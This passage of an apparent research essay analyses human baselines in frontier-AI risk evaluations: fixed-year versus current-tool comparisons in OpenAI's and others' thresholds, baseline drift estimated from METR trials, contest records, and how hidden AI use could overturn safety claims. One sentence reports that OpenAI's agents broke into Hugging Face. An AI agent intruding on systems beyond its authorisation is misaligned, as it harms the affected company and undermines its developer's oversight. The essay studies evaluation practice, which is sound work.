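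*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment that measured people's unaided ability to solve logic puzzles before and after a phase in which they could request simulated AI help. People who put more effort into solving puzzles independently improved more. How often they asked for help made no difference once the analysis accounted for their initial ability and independent effort.

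Frequent AI use alone may therefore be an unreliable sign that a recruit has weak unaided skills. Evaluators who record baseliners' past AI use should also ask what they used it for, especially whether it did the work that the test measures.

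## Should models be compared with unaided people or with people using today's AI?

If people refuse to work without AI, or have become less skilled at working without it, evaluators could let them use it. Baseliners would bring the AI tools they use at work, and control groups could use any chatbot except the model under test. Contamination would mostly disappear, because almost all AI use would be allowed. But the baseline would no longer measure what people can do without AI, and a dangerous model could pass the test more easily.

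Evaluators can compare a model with a fixed-date baseline or with the tools available now. Those tools include rival companies' models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A third option is to require the model to match, on its own, the performance of a practitioner who works with AI.

### OpenAI's reference years

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the capabilities that oblige the company to add safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

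OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 2021, but that was the last full year before ChatGPT. Some AI tools were already available. GitHub released a preview of Copilot that summer, and DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenAI addresses this elsewhere in the document, in its criteria for which risks to track. A risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021 and without frontier AI. OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as one influence on these criteria.

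The word "unlimited" also matters because AI may mainly save time. If it does, a short session favours people who have AI, and a novice with old tools and several months might close much of the gap. Participants in OpenAI's own 2024 trial worked for five hours at most.

For AI research, OpenAI uses a later baseline year, 2024. A model is High if its effect, relative to that baseline, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, so its researchers presumably already used AI in 2024. A fixed-date baseline can therefore include the use of that year's AI.

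These thresholds still seem to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, and called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach. In August, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, still linked to the April 2025 version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new processes, such as safety cases and a safety review at each stage of development, but the company does not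 seem to have published new thresholds.

The May document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sorts risks into numbered tiers and repeats the 2021 wording in one of them. The table lists the comparisons in both documents.

| Capability and level | OpenAI document | Comparison | Reference year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | April 2025 | Novices with unlimited access to older tools | 2021 |
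| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, Tier 1 | May 2026 | Publicly available information or search engines | None |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, Tier 2 | May 2026 | Novices with unlimited access to older tools | 2021 |
| Cybersecurity, High | April 2025 | "Existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks | None |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | April 2025 | Well-defended real systems, with no human in the comparison | None |
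| AI self-improvement, High | April 2025 | OpenAI's own researchers | 2024 |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | April 2025 | Speed of progress, or a "superhuman" research agent | 2024 for speed, none for the agent |
| Loss of control, Tiers 1 to 3 | May 2026 | "Expert humans" | None |

As worded, OpenAI's Tier 1 and Tier 2 for biological and other weapons could both apply to the same result. Suppose that novices complete a proxy task 10 per cent of the time with 2021 tools and 26 per cent of the time with a current search engine that shows AI answers. A new model raises this to 28 per cent. The gain is 2 points over the search engine, which sounds like the "minimal advantage" of Tier 1, but 18 points over the 2021 tools, which could well be the "meaningful" help of Tier 2. OpenAI would probably apply the higher tier.

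The loss-of-control tiers depend on whether a model falls short of expert humans, roughly equals one, or outperforms the best of them on most complex projects. OpenAI doesn't say whether the experts can use AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that RAND has made the same criticism of capability thresholds in general. The omission can determine which tier a model is placed in, because an expert programmer with a current coding agent sets a much higher standard than one without.

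Other companies use different baselines. Amazon compares against publicly available tools, so its baseline changes as those tools improve. Anthropic's biology controls were fixed to a single year, 2023. For AI research, Anthropic tests whether AI has doubled the pace of its work for a sustained period, which implies a comparison with Anthropic working without AI.

### The boiling frog

The best argument for a fixed date is the "boiling frog" problem that one practitioner described to Paskov and colleagues. Suppose a developer treats a gain of more than 10 percentage points as dangerous. Novices complete the proxy task 10 per cent of the time with 2021 tools, and 18, 26 and 34 per cent of the time with the developer's next three models. If the baseline is updated with each release, every model shows a gain of 8 points and passes. Compared with 2021 tools, the gains are 8, 16 and 24 points,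 so the second model already exceeds the threshold.

Expressing the threshold as a ratio makes this worse. The three models multiply the success rate by 1.8, 1.44 and 1.31 in turn, so each release looks more modest than the last. A developer who had promised to act if a release doubled the success rate would never have acted, although novices now succeed 3.4 times as often as they did before the first release.

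Small steps are also hard to detect. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. If a trial of that size is split equally between people with 2021 tools and people with the third model, it has about an 89 per cent chance of finding a significant difference between 10 and 34 per cent. If the controls have the second model instead, the difference is between 26 and 34 per cent, and the chance falls to about 15 per cent. Raising it to 80 per cent would take about 510 people in each group, compared with 43 when the controls have 2021 tools. A developer who runs trials of ordinary size against the previous model will therefore usually report no significant uplift, even if every release adds some.

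Each of these trials also needs new participants. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that researchers can't rerun an uplift study like a static benchmark when reviewers ask about another model. A developer who compares every model with the latest tools has to repeat the whole study each time, including the control group. If the baseline date is fixed, an old control group stays relevant in principle, but only if the assisted group does the same tasks under the same conditions.

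Rules about when to test can also miss small gains in capability. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, but incremental updates only if their capability has risen unexpectedly and significantly. Several ordinary updates could therefore go untested. If a developer then compared the next frontier model with the latest update, it would miss the capability those updates had added, which a comparison with a 2021 baseline would include.

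### Can anyone still measure 2021?

The obvious objection is that evaluators can no longer recreate the conditions of 2021. They can restrict people to archived web pages and old software, but can't make them forget what they have since learned from chatbots or restore habits they have lost. In most cases nobody gave today's proxy tasks to novices in 2021, so the 10 per cent in the example would have to be an estimate.

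A rough estimate may still be good enough. If the true 2021 figure is anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent, the first model's gain is between 3 and 13 points, and the developer can't tell whether it passes the 10-point threshold. The second model's gain is between 11 and 21 points, which passes whatever the true figure is. Errors in the old baseline matter less as models score further above it. Unfortunately, they matter most for the first model to come close to the threshold, which is the model the threshold is meant to catch.

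A developer could also compare each model with the one before and add up the differences, much as statisticians build some long-run price indices by linking year-on-year changes. In the example, 8 + 8 + 8 gives the correct total of 24 points. But the uncertainty accumulates too: with 110 new participants for each of the three comparisons, the 95 per cent interval around the total is roughly 24 plus or minus 26 points, compared with plus or minus 15 for one direct trial with 110 participants. The running total therefore corrects the bias of looking at one step at a time, but a precise estimate requires large trials.

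The reference year may also change. OpenAI already uses 2021 for weapons and 2024 for research, and it is rewriting the framework. If a new version measured novices against the tools of 2026, and those tools already gave them a 34 per cent success rate, the 10-point alarm would next go off above 44 per cent. If a company updates its reference year with each new edition, its baseline still moves, but less often and in larger steps.

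### What does one more release add?

The argument for assessing marginal risk is that a comparison with a fixed date doesn't measure the effect of releasing a particular model. Suppose novices succeed 34 per cent of the time with a rival's published open-weight model, and equally often with a developer's new model. The new model adds 24 points compared with 2021 but nothing compared with what anyone can already download, so withholding it would protect nobody and would deprive legitimate users of it.

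To compare a new model with today's AI, evaluators have to know what attackers can get from other models. Suppose a rival offers its model only through its own website, with safeguards that hold novices to 14 per cent. A new model that scores the same in capability tests but has no safeguards would then add 20 points. The rival can also improve its safeguards next month or withdraw the model, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. An open-weight model is therefore a much more stable part of the baseline than a hosted one.

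Trials that give control groups current AI tools also have to decide whether those tools should refuse dangerous questions. If controls use a public chatbot that refuses, they may score lower than a determined attacker who gets around the refusals, which would make the new model's uplift look too large. Giving them a version without refusals requires cooperation from the rival company that makes the chatbot. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using open-weight models, which they can modify themselves.

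Marginal risk also depends on the order in which companies release. Suppose novices score 26 per cent with the best public model, and two developers each have an unreleased model that would raise this to 34. The first release adds 8 points and the second adds none. If each developer expects the other to go ahead, each can argue that its own release makes no difference, and both will release, although novices would have stayed at 26 per cent if both had waited. Over three or four rounds, small increases again add up to a large one, with the responsibility spread over several companies.

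OpenAI partly guards against this by using the two baselines at different stages. It first judges whether a model has reached a capability level by comparing it with the fixed-year baseline. Then, when deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient, its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of how those developers protect them.

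Under a separate section on marginal risk, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's.

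The last condition sets no minimum level of safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 65 per cent and still have the stronger safeguards. If another company then released an equally capable model that blocked 30 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 35. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent this, but the weaker rivals' safeguards are, the less OpenAI adds to the total risk by weakening its own. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related complaint that the parts on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance and so don't commit the company to much. OpenAI's announcements in 2026 describe tighter safeguards, and it has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, so a downward slide is so far hypothetical.

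Comparisons with today's tools also miss that people get better at using AI after a model comes out. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that researchers often confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with the question that matters more for safety, which is how well they would do if a company launched the model and they had a few years to learn to use it. Another interviewee thought a complete novice at generative AI would show little uplift at first but might succeed after six months of learning about it. A marginal-risk trial run before release measures only what people can do with today's skills.

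Companies have an easy way to measure a model's marginal effect on ordinary work. One interviewee pointed out that they often release products in stages anyway, so people who don't have the new model yet can serve as a comparison group. Nobody has to give up the AI they are used to, which would have avoided METR's problem of people refusing to do so. But the method works only if a company chooses who gets early access for reasons unrelated to skill or enthusiasm, and it won't help with weapons, since no company can measure how well its customers are doing at making them.

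### The expert with an AI agent

If an evaluator wants to know whether a model performs like an expert security analyst, there is a reasonable case for comparing it with analysts who use AI, as analysts now do. Unaided analysts may be hard to recruit and out of practice, and their results would describe a way of working that the profession is giving up. The case is stronger where a threshold is about replacing people in their jobs, because an employer considering whether to replace an analyst will look at what she produces with her usual tools.

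An AI-assisted baseline can be misleading as a bar for danger. Suppose an expert solves 65 of 100 tasks unaided and 80 with last year's AI, and a new model solves 70 on its own. Because the model falls 10 tasks short of the AI-assisted expert, a developer could claim that it lacks expert ability. But anyone who can run the model can now get better results than the expert did alone. If the unaided expert's skill was enough to do serious harm, better tools for experts don't make the model any safer.

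An AI-assisted baseline also rises with every model release. If the experts could use the new model too, it would almost never outperform them. An expert can submit the model's answers unchanged, so with reasonable judgement she should do at least as well as it does. Under this reading, a model could reach the top loss-of-control tier, where it outperforms the most expert humans, only when those experts made its answers worse. That result would be useful for identifying when humans no longer contribute anything to a job, but it would come very late as a warning.

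A similar problem may affect a newer proposal from OpenAI's leaders. In late 2026, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human capabilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and "alongside advances in human capabilities". If those advances include what people can do with AI, a better model raises the human standard and therefore the limit, which allows a better model. The proposal would need to specify which humans the limits refer to. OpenAI also suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity needs no human baseline, but a limit relative to humans would still need some way to place them on that scale.

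### Novices, experts and researchers

For misuse by novices, the bar should be what people can do unaided, or what they could do at a fixed date, as close to unaided as anyone can estimate. The harm depends on the level a novice reaches. If a trained specialist in 2021 had enough skill to cause a disaster, so does a novice whom a model raises to that level, however much better today's specialists are. A comparison with current tools becomes relevant afterwards, when the developer decides how to release the model and considers what withholding it would achieve. OpenAI applies the comparisons in this order, which seems right. In the reverse order, the developer might judge the model harmless at the start and never consider safeguards.

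This reasoning works better for biology than for cybersecurity. A laboratory problem that was hard in 2021 is about as hard now. But software defenders repair flaws and use AI too, so an attacker with the skills of a 2021 professional may no longer get into a well-defended system (though many systems are badly out of date). OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't specify a year, and refer to "reasonably hardened" targets at the High level and "hardened" ones at the Critical level. As long as evaluators keep the test systems current, the standard rises with the defences, which is probably what a cyber threshold should do. Evaluators should therefore test people and models against the same up-to-date targets, because a success rate from three years ago comes from a different test.

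OpenAI's Critical level in biology includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. If no one has ever done this with any tools, the baseline success rate is zero both in 2021 and today, so the choice of baseline makes no difference to that outcome. The choice does matter for proxy tasks, which experts can partly do. A well-resourced team would use the best AI it could get, so the controls in a trial of such teams should have it too. But if the worry is that a team could use the model in place of a scarce specialist, the evaluator should compare the model with the specialist working unaided, because the team lacks her unaided skill.

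In AI research, unlike in other fields, a baseline from a fixed past date doesn't require anyone to work without AI, because companies have records of how fast they worked. OpenAI places a model at the Critical level if it helps produce a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and if this pace continues for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

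The record doesn't show why the pace changed, though. Suppose a company now works three times as fast as in 2024, and more staff and computing power account for a factor of 1.6. If the effects multiply, AI accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9. The company would score 3 on OpenAI's test, which has a threshold of 5. It would score 1.9 on Anthropic's test, which counts only the part due to AI and has a threshold of 2. Anthropic's test is closer to its threshold in this example, but it requires an estimate of how fast the staff would have worked without AI. METR's trials showed that people are bad at estimating this for their own work.

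A company could also miss a doubling in the pace of research by looking at one model at a time. If each of three successive models speeds up research by 25 per cent, together they multiply the pace by 1.95. Anthropic's test needs a fixed starting point for the same reason that a test of novices does.

A speed test also produces its result late. At four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months to confirm that the pace was sustained would have built about three more generations. OpenAI's alternative, which it calls a leading indicator, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and it matters a great deal which human the agent has to beat. Unaided researchers are probably the right choice, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model that does slightly better than an unaided researcher, but could not hire thousands of researchers to work alongside them. The copies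 could speed up research enormously even if each did worse than a good scientist with an AI assistant.

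## How quickly does a human baseline go out of date?

An old baseline measured without AI, such as the 30 tasks the hypothetical novices solved, remains a valid record of what those people did that year, but it eventually stops describing people today.

Human baselines that allow AI use go out of date for three reasons. The tools improve, so the same person does better with this year's chatbot than with last year's. People also get better at using the same tools. And the pool of practitioners changes, as people who never worked without AI join a profession and others leave it. To measure the effect of tools alone, researchers could give the same people last year's model and this year's. To measure the effect of skill, they could give the same model to new and experienced users. Simply repeating an old study would not separate the three effects.

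An old baseline usually makes a model look too strong, which is the opposite of the effect of hidden AI use. If people with AI now do better than the old baseline, it understates what they can do. The bias can reverse when an evaluator wants to know what people can do now without AI. If they have lost skill, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested some doctors had, the old baseline is too high and the model looks too weak.

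### An estimate from METR's two trials

METR's two timed trials of software developers give a rough estimate of how quickly a baseline goes out of date. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long for the ten developers who returned for the second. For a task whose unaided time stayed the same, an AI-assisted baseline from the first trial would overstate the time needed with AI in the second by about 45% (1.19 / 0.82 = 1.45).

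About seven months separate the middles of the trials, if the second, which began in August 2025, ran until early 2026. Assuming that the change was smooth, the time until a baseline is wrong by a factor E is

months = 7 × ln(E) / ln(1.45).

This gives about four months for a 1.25-fold error. An error that size is a reasonable point to start worrying, because a METR researcher has written that different conventions for human baseline times could change time horizons by more than 1.25 times anyway.

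On these figures, an unaided baseline would have been too short in spring 2025 for developers who used AI, who needed 119 minutes for tasks with a 100-minute baseline. It would have matched their times around July, by coincidence, and was too long by late 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39 for the first trial and from 0.62 to 1.09 for the returning developers. A ratio of 1.05 in both trials, and so no drift, would fit these intervals, but two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If the trials are treated as independent, the range for the factor of 1.45 is about 1.05 to 2.0, which narrowly excludes zero drift. At the low end, a baseline would take about two and a half years to be wrong by a factor of 1.25. At the high end, it would take little more than two months.

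This range accounts only for chance. The 1.19 is an average over all 16 developers in the first trial, and only ten of them took part in the second. If AI had slowed those ten by 13 per cent instead of 19, the range would include zero drift. A difference of that size is quite possible with so few people, so the data don't rule out zero drift. They don't rule out fast drift either, because the developers and tasks missing from the second trial are probably those that AI helps most. METR thinks that developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

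The 47 new developers in the second trial took 0.96 times as long with AI as without it. Comparing them with the first trial's developers gives a factor of 1.24 and a lifetime of about seven months, but these are different people working on different projects. The new and returning developers differ by a factor of 1.17, which equals about three months of the estimated drift. An evaluator who repeats a baseline with new recruits could easily mistake a difference between the groups for a change over time.

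Baselines may not go out of date at a steady rate. If most of the change came when developers switched to coding agents, a baseline measured just before the switch went out of date almost immediately, while one measured just after it could last much longer.

On these numbers, models have improved faster than people's speed when using them. The same METR researcher estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold over nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months. A factor of 1.45 is roughly half a doubling, so updating a seven-month-old AI-assisted baseline would shift a model's time horizon by about two months of progress. That shift hardly matters for a trend over several years, but it could matter to a developer whose model is just under a threshold.

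### What AI users say about themselves

METR's survey of technical workers gives another estimate. The median answer was that AI multiplied the value of respondents' work by 1.3 in March 2025 (from memory) and by 2 in March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. The increase from 1.3 to 2 is a factor of 1.54 in a year, which would put a baseline off by a factor of 1.25 after about six months. The forecast implies that the same error would take a full year to build up from March 2026.

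People tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. If respondents exaggerate by the same factor every year, the exaggeration cancels out when one year's estimate is divided by another's, so the drift estimate may be more accurate than the numbers it comes from. But nobody knows whether the factor is constant, and people who now use AI all day may remember last year's tools as worse than they were.

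METR doubted the largest answers. Seven people gave a multiplier of ten or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusually strong views on AI.

The survey is more informative about skill. On average, respondents had programmed for 12 years, used AI for programming for 19 months and used agents for seven. So a typical respondent started using agents in late summer 2025, about when METR's second trial began. That trial may have measured people who were still learning. If so, some of the drift was still to come. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a study repeated after about six months would be hard to compare with the original. The survey's figure is also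 about six months, but the agreement is weak evidence because the practitioner gave an opinion and the survey relied on self-reports.

| Evidence | Change with AI | Period | Time until a baseline is wrong by 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trials, returning developers | 1.45-fold faster (range 1.05 to 2.0) | About 7 months | About 4 months (2 months to 2.5 years) |
| METR's trials, new developers | 1.24-fold faster | About 7 months | About 7 months |
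| METR's survey, recalled | 1.54-fold more value | 12 months | About 6 months |
| METR's survey, forecast | 1.25-fold more value | 12 months | 12 months |

All of these figures concern software, where AI tools have spread quickly, so they are weak evidence about laboratory work. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices without it, so a baseline for that kind of work may go out of date much more slowly.

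Replacing an old baseline may also become more expensive. METR points out that trials could cost more over time, because the extra effort of doing a task without AI grows as the tools improve. Evaluators who need new unaided baselines would have the same problem.

### How soon can anyone have the same tools?

An evaluator needs to know which tools people can get, as well as how skill and habits change what people do with them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so the delay between a closed model and an open-weight one of equal ability roughly limits how long a company can control a capability. Some attackers will get the capability sooner by evading the closed model's safeguards.

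In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

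The open-weight models were also cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Opus 4.6 about $15 on tasks that both always solved. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests. So a person who could not afford the best closed model, or was banned by its maker, could have had similar help on the short tasks within about four months.

AISI grades its tasks by how much cybersecurity experience they require. An "apprentice" task typically needs one to three years and an "expert" task ten or more. These grades can still accurately describe how hard a task is without AI but become poor predictors of who can do it. If a free model solves most apprentice tasks, a data analyst with no security training may be able to solve them by using it.

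Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depend on what is measured. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month figure is an average since January 2026 and corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's general capability index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cybersecurity, the list gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. It also includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

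The Decoder reports a similar figure from Lyptus Research, which found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones on offensive cyber tasks. Lyptus also estimated that cyber time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, the best open model has about half the time horizon of the best closed one at any given time. The same study found that GPT-5.3 Codex reached a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (units of text) and 10.5 hours with ten million. Evaluators who fix the date of a control group's tools should therefore also fix the token budget, since the larger budget alone more than tripled the horizon.

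An open model can trail the frontier by only a few months and still be much less capable. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested the open-weight Kimi K3, and The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Two closed models had made unusually large gains in April 2026. An open model released that summer with a lag of four to seven months would match models from before those gains, so it would score far below the frontier even if the lag hadn't changed. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps.

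These delays limit how long a comparison with today's tools stays useful. Suppose a developer tests a new closed model against a control group using the best open-weight model, and finds a substantial gain. If open models are five months behind, anyone can download a model about as good as the tested one five months later, and the closed model would show little or no gain over a new control group using it. A trial can take up much of those five months. The eight-week biology trial by Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025, and by the time its results came out in 2026, open-weight models had probably caught up with many of the systems it tested, at least in general ability.

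### Contest records

Few evaluators can afford to recruit new baseliners every few months. Contests are a cheap alternative because many skilled people have already attempted the tasks and the organisers have published the results. Contest results are probably the most common old baselines, but the contestants competed under the contest's own rules, often years ago, with whatever tools they had.

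Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built Cybench from 40 tasks in four hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They rated each task's difficulty by its first-solve time, the time the fastest team took, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Evaluators still use these ratings. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists results for four models by Cybench's difficulty levels, but cautions that the levels "do not always reflect AI model performance".

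A first-solve time is unusually sensitive to AI use because it depends on a single team. Suppose the fastest of 100 teams would take 60 minutes without AI, and a team that would have taken 90 minutes halves its time with a chatbot. The first-solve time falls by 25 per cent, to 45 minutes, while the geometric mean over all 100 teams falls by less than 1 per cent. If each team has an independent 2 per cent chance of using AI, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. First-solve times from new contests could therefore become AI-assisted long before typical results do.

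The records in Cybench are probably much less affected. Most of the teams could have used ChatGPT or another chatbot where the contest's rules allowed it. But without step-by-step guidance, the best agents that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 solved no task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes. A contestant's chatbot would have been no better than those agents, and usually worse, so it could not have solved the longer tasks alone, though it could have helped with single steps such as explaining unfamiliar code. The records for the short tasks are more doubtful, because agents succeeded in most of their attempts at those tasks.

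Zhang and colleagues chose recent contests partly so that models would be less likely to have seen the solutions in training. But the winners of recent contests may have used AI, so older contests are more likely to provide unaided human results.

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 machine learning competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. It uses final rankings copied between May and August 2024, but the human results are as old as the competitions. One competition, on the stability of mRNA vaccines, dates from 2020, and another, on reading ancient scrolls, from 2023. An agent receives a medal if its score would have earned one at the time. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, bronze goes to the top 10 per cent.

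Some contestants in the later competitions may have used chatbots, depending on the rules. The top places were probably still human work, since the best agent that Chan and colleagues tested, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, beat the median team in only 29 per cent of competitions. GPT-4o in the same set-up did so in 14 per cent. They also checked whether GPT-4o relied on memorised solutions by rewriting the competition descriptions to make them harder to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4 per cent of competitions with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5 per cent with the originals.

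The larger problem is that machine learning has advanced since the competitions were held. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agents often have newer technology than the contestants did, which may make old competitions easier for the agents. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all teams using today's software could beat a bronze score from 2019. A model that just beats that score would have been in the top tenth in 2019 but would be average now. However, people had weeks or months to work on a competition and the agents had 24 hours, which favors the people.

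Claims based on the medals are easily repeated without saying when the humans competed. The o1-preview agent won seven gold medals on average, and Kaggle requires only five for its Grandmaster title, but Chan and colleagues include the warning about newer technology when they make that comparison. *The FM Agent* (2025) uses results on the same benchmark to suggest that its agent can exceed "the majority of human machine learning researchers" on specific complex tasks. The rankings compare agents with the people who entered those competitions, using the tools they had then. Nobody has compared agents on these tasks with researchers who now work with agents of their own.

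Codeforces ratings go out of date differently because they are relative. A competitor's rating depends on how they place against others, so the human data are as recent as the latest contest, but the meaning of a given rating changes with who else is competing. The signs of AI reliance in users' practice records, described earlier, are indirect evidence that some people use AI in contests too.

If a quarter of competitors use AI that makes them play like someone rated 400 points higher, the average strength of the field rises by 100 points. If the website keeps the average rating roughly constant, people who compete without AI and models would both be rated about 100 points lower than before, even if their ability hasn't changed. Under the usual rating formula, a competitor with a 100-point advantage wins about 64 per cent of the time. A developer who compared the model's new rating with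 the level that experts held in 2020 would underestimate the model and be falsely reassured.

| Record | When people produced it | Rule on AI for contestants | Evidence of AI in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-solve times in Cybench | 2022 to 2024 | Set by each of the four contests | Indirect: agents in 2024 solved only the tasks with first-solve times up to 11 minutes, so longer times are probably close to unaided |
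| Kaggle rankings in MLE-bench | Whenever each competition ran, up to 2024 | Set by each competition | Indirect: the best agent in 2024 beat the median team in 29 per cent of competitions |
| Codeforces ratings | Continuously, up to the present | No enforced limit | Signs of AI reliance in practice records |

Some human reference points have no clear date because they are estimates. To extend its time horizons to contest mathematics, METR needed to know how long people take on each question of the AIME, an American school competition with 15 questions and a three-hour limit. One of its researchers, who had sat the exam four times, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. Spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, that gives about 5 minutes for the shortest and 24 for the longest, before any allowance for wrong answers. METR also estimated the lengths of about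 24 of the 170 tasks in its original software suite, because nobody had completed them successfully. Such estimates depend on how the estimator imagines the work being done. In 2020 an estimator would have pictured a person working alone, but one who has now used agents for two years may allow for their help without noticing.

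## How can a safety argument use a baseline that may be contaminated or old?

Few evaluators can be certain that none of their baseliners used AI, and every baseline soon becomes old. An imperfect baseline can still support an inability argument if the evaluator works out how large an error in the baseline would change the conclusion, then checks whether the error could be that large. In the running example, novices who promised to work without AI passed 30 per cent of the tasks and the model passed 25 per cent.

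### Recording who took the test, with what and when

The evaluator first records the reference population, the tools participants were allowed to use and the dates when they worked. Readers need the population to know whose ability the 30 per cent describes, and the list of tools to know what counts as a breach. From the dates, they can work out which chatbots a rule-breaker could have used, and so roughly how much help that person could have got.

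A good statement of how baseline participants used AI can be short. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems design experiments and compares them with 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The researchers all used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write their code, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This rule keeps AI out of the skill being tested, and allowing it for coding probably makes recruitment easier.

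*TasteVal* has at least two researchers attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline, so one cheat can distort the baseline, just as one cheat can distort a contest's first-solve time. If one researcher in ten broke the rule, about 19 per cent of the tasks with two attempts would have at least one attempt by a cheat.

### How many hidden users would overturn the claim?

The evaluator should answer this before looking for cheats, because the answer determines how thorough the search has to be. If a share c of the baseliners secretly used AI and passed 60 per cent of the tasks, the mixture formula, run backwards, gives

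unaided pass rate = (30 − 60c) / (1 − c).

The claim that the model does worse than unaided novices fails once this rate drops to the model's 25 per cent. Setting the two equal gives 30 − 60c = 25 − 25c, so 35c = 5 and c is one seventh, or about 14 per cent. In a group of 30, the claim survives four hidden users but not five. In general,

overturning share = (baseline − model) / (aided rate − model).

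The aided rate of 60 per cent is often the least certain number here, because the evaluator doesn't know which AI the cheating participants used or how well they used it. The table shows the answer for different aided rates, and for a model that scores only 10 per cent.

| Pass rate of novices with AI | Overturning share, model at 25% | Overturning share, model at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 67% |
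| 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 14% | 40% |
| 80% | 9% | 29% |
| 100% | 7% | 22% |

The bottom row is useful because it needs no estimate of the aided rate. If the evaluator can show that fewer than one baseliner in fifteen used AI, the model's 25 per cent is still below the unaided rate, even if every aided baseliner succeeded. Otherwise the evaluator has to measure the aided rate by giving a few new baseliners the best AI that was public on the original dates. Using today's AI would overstate how much AI use could have raised an old baseline.

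Fewer cheats are enough to overturn the conclusion if they were weaker than the other novices, because AI then raised their pass rate by more. The share of cheats needed is the 5-point gap divided by the number of points AI added to their pass rate. If 8 per cent of them would have passed without AI, AI added 52 points, so the share is 5/52, or just under 10 per cent.

With 30 baseliners and 100 tasks, a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance, so the claim would fail even if no baseliner had cheated. If the model scored 10 per cent, the 95 per cent interval for the gap would run from about 10 to about 30 points. The cautious choice is to put the low end into the formula, which cuts the overturning share from 40 per cent to about 20 per cent.

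### Limiting the number of hidden users

The evaluator now has to show that fewer than five of the 30 novices cheated. Finding no cheaters isn't enough, because the monitoring may be poor. Suppose it catches each cheater with a probability of one half, independently. If five people had cheated, the chance of catching none would be 0.5 to the fifth power, or 3 per cent, so catching none is fairly strong evidence that fewer than five cheated. Catching one is weaker evidence, because the chance of catching one or none would be 19 per cent if five had cheated.

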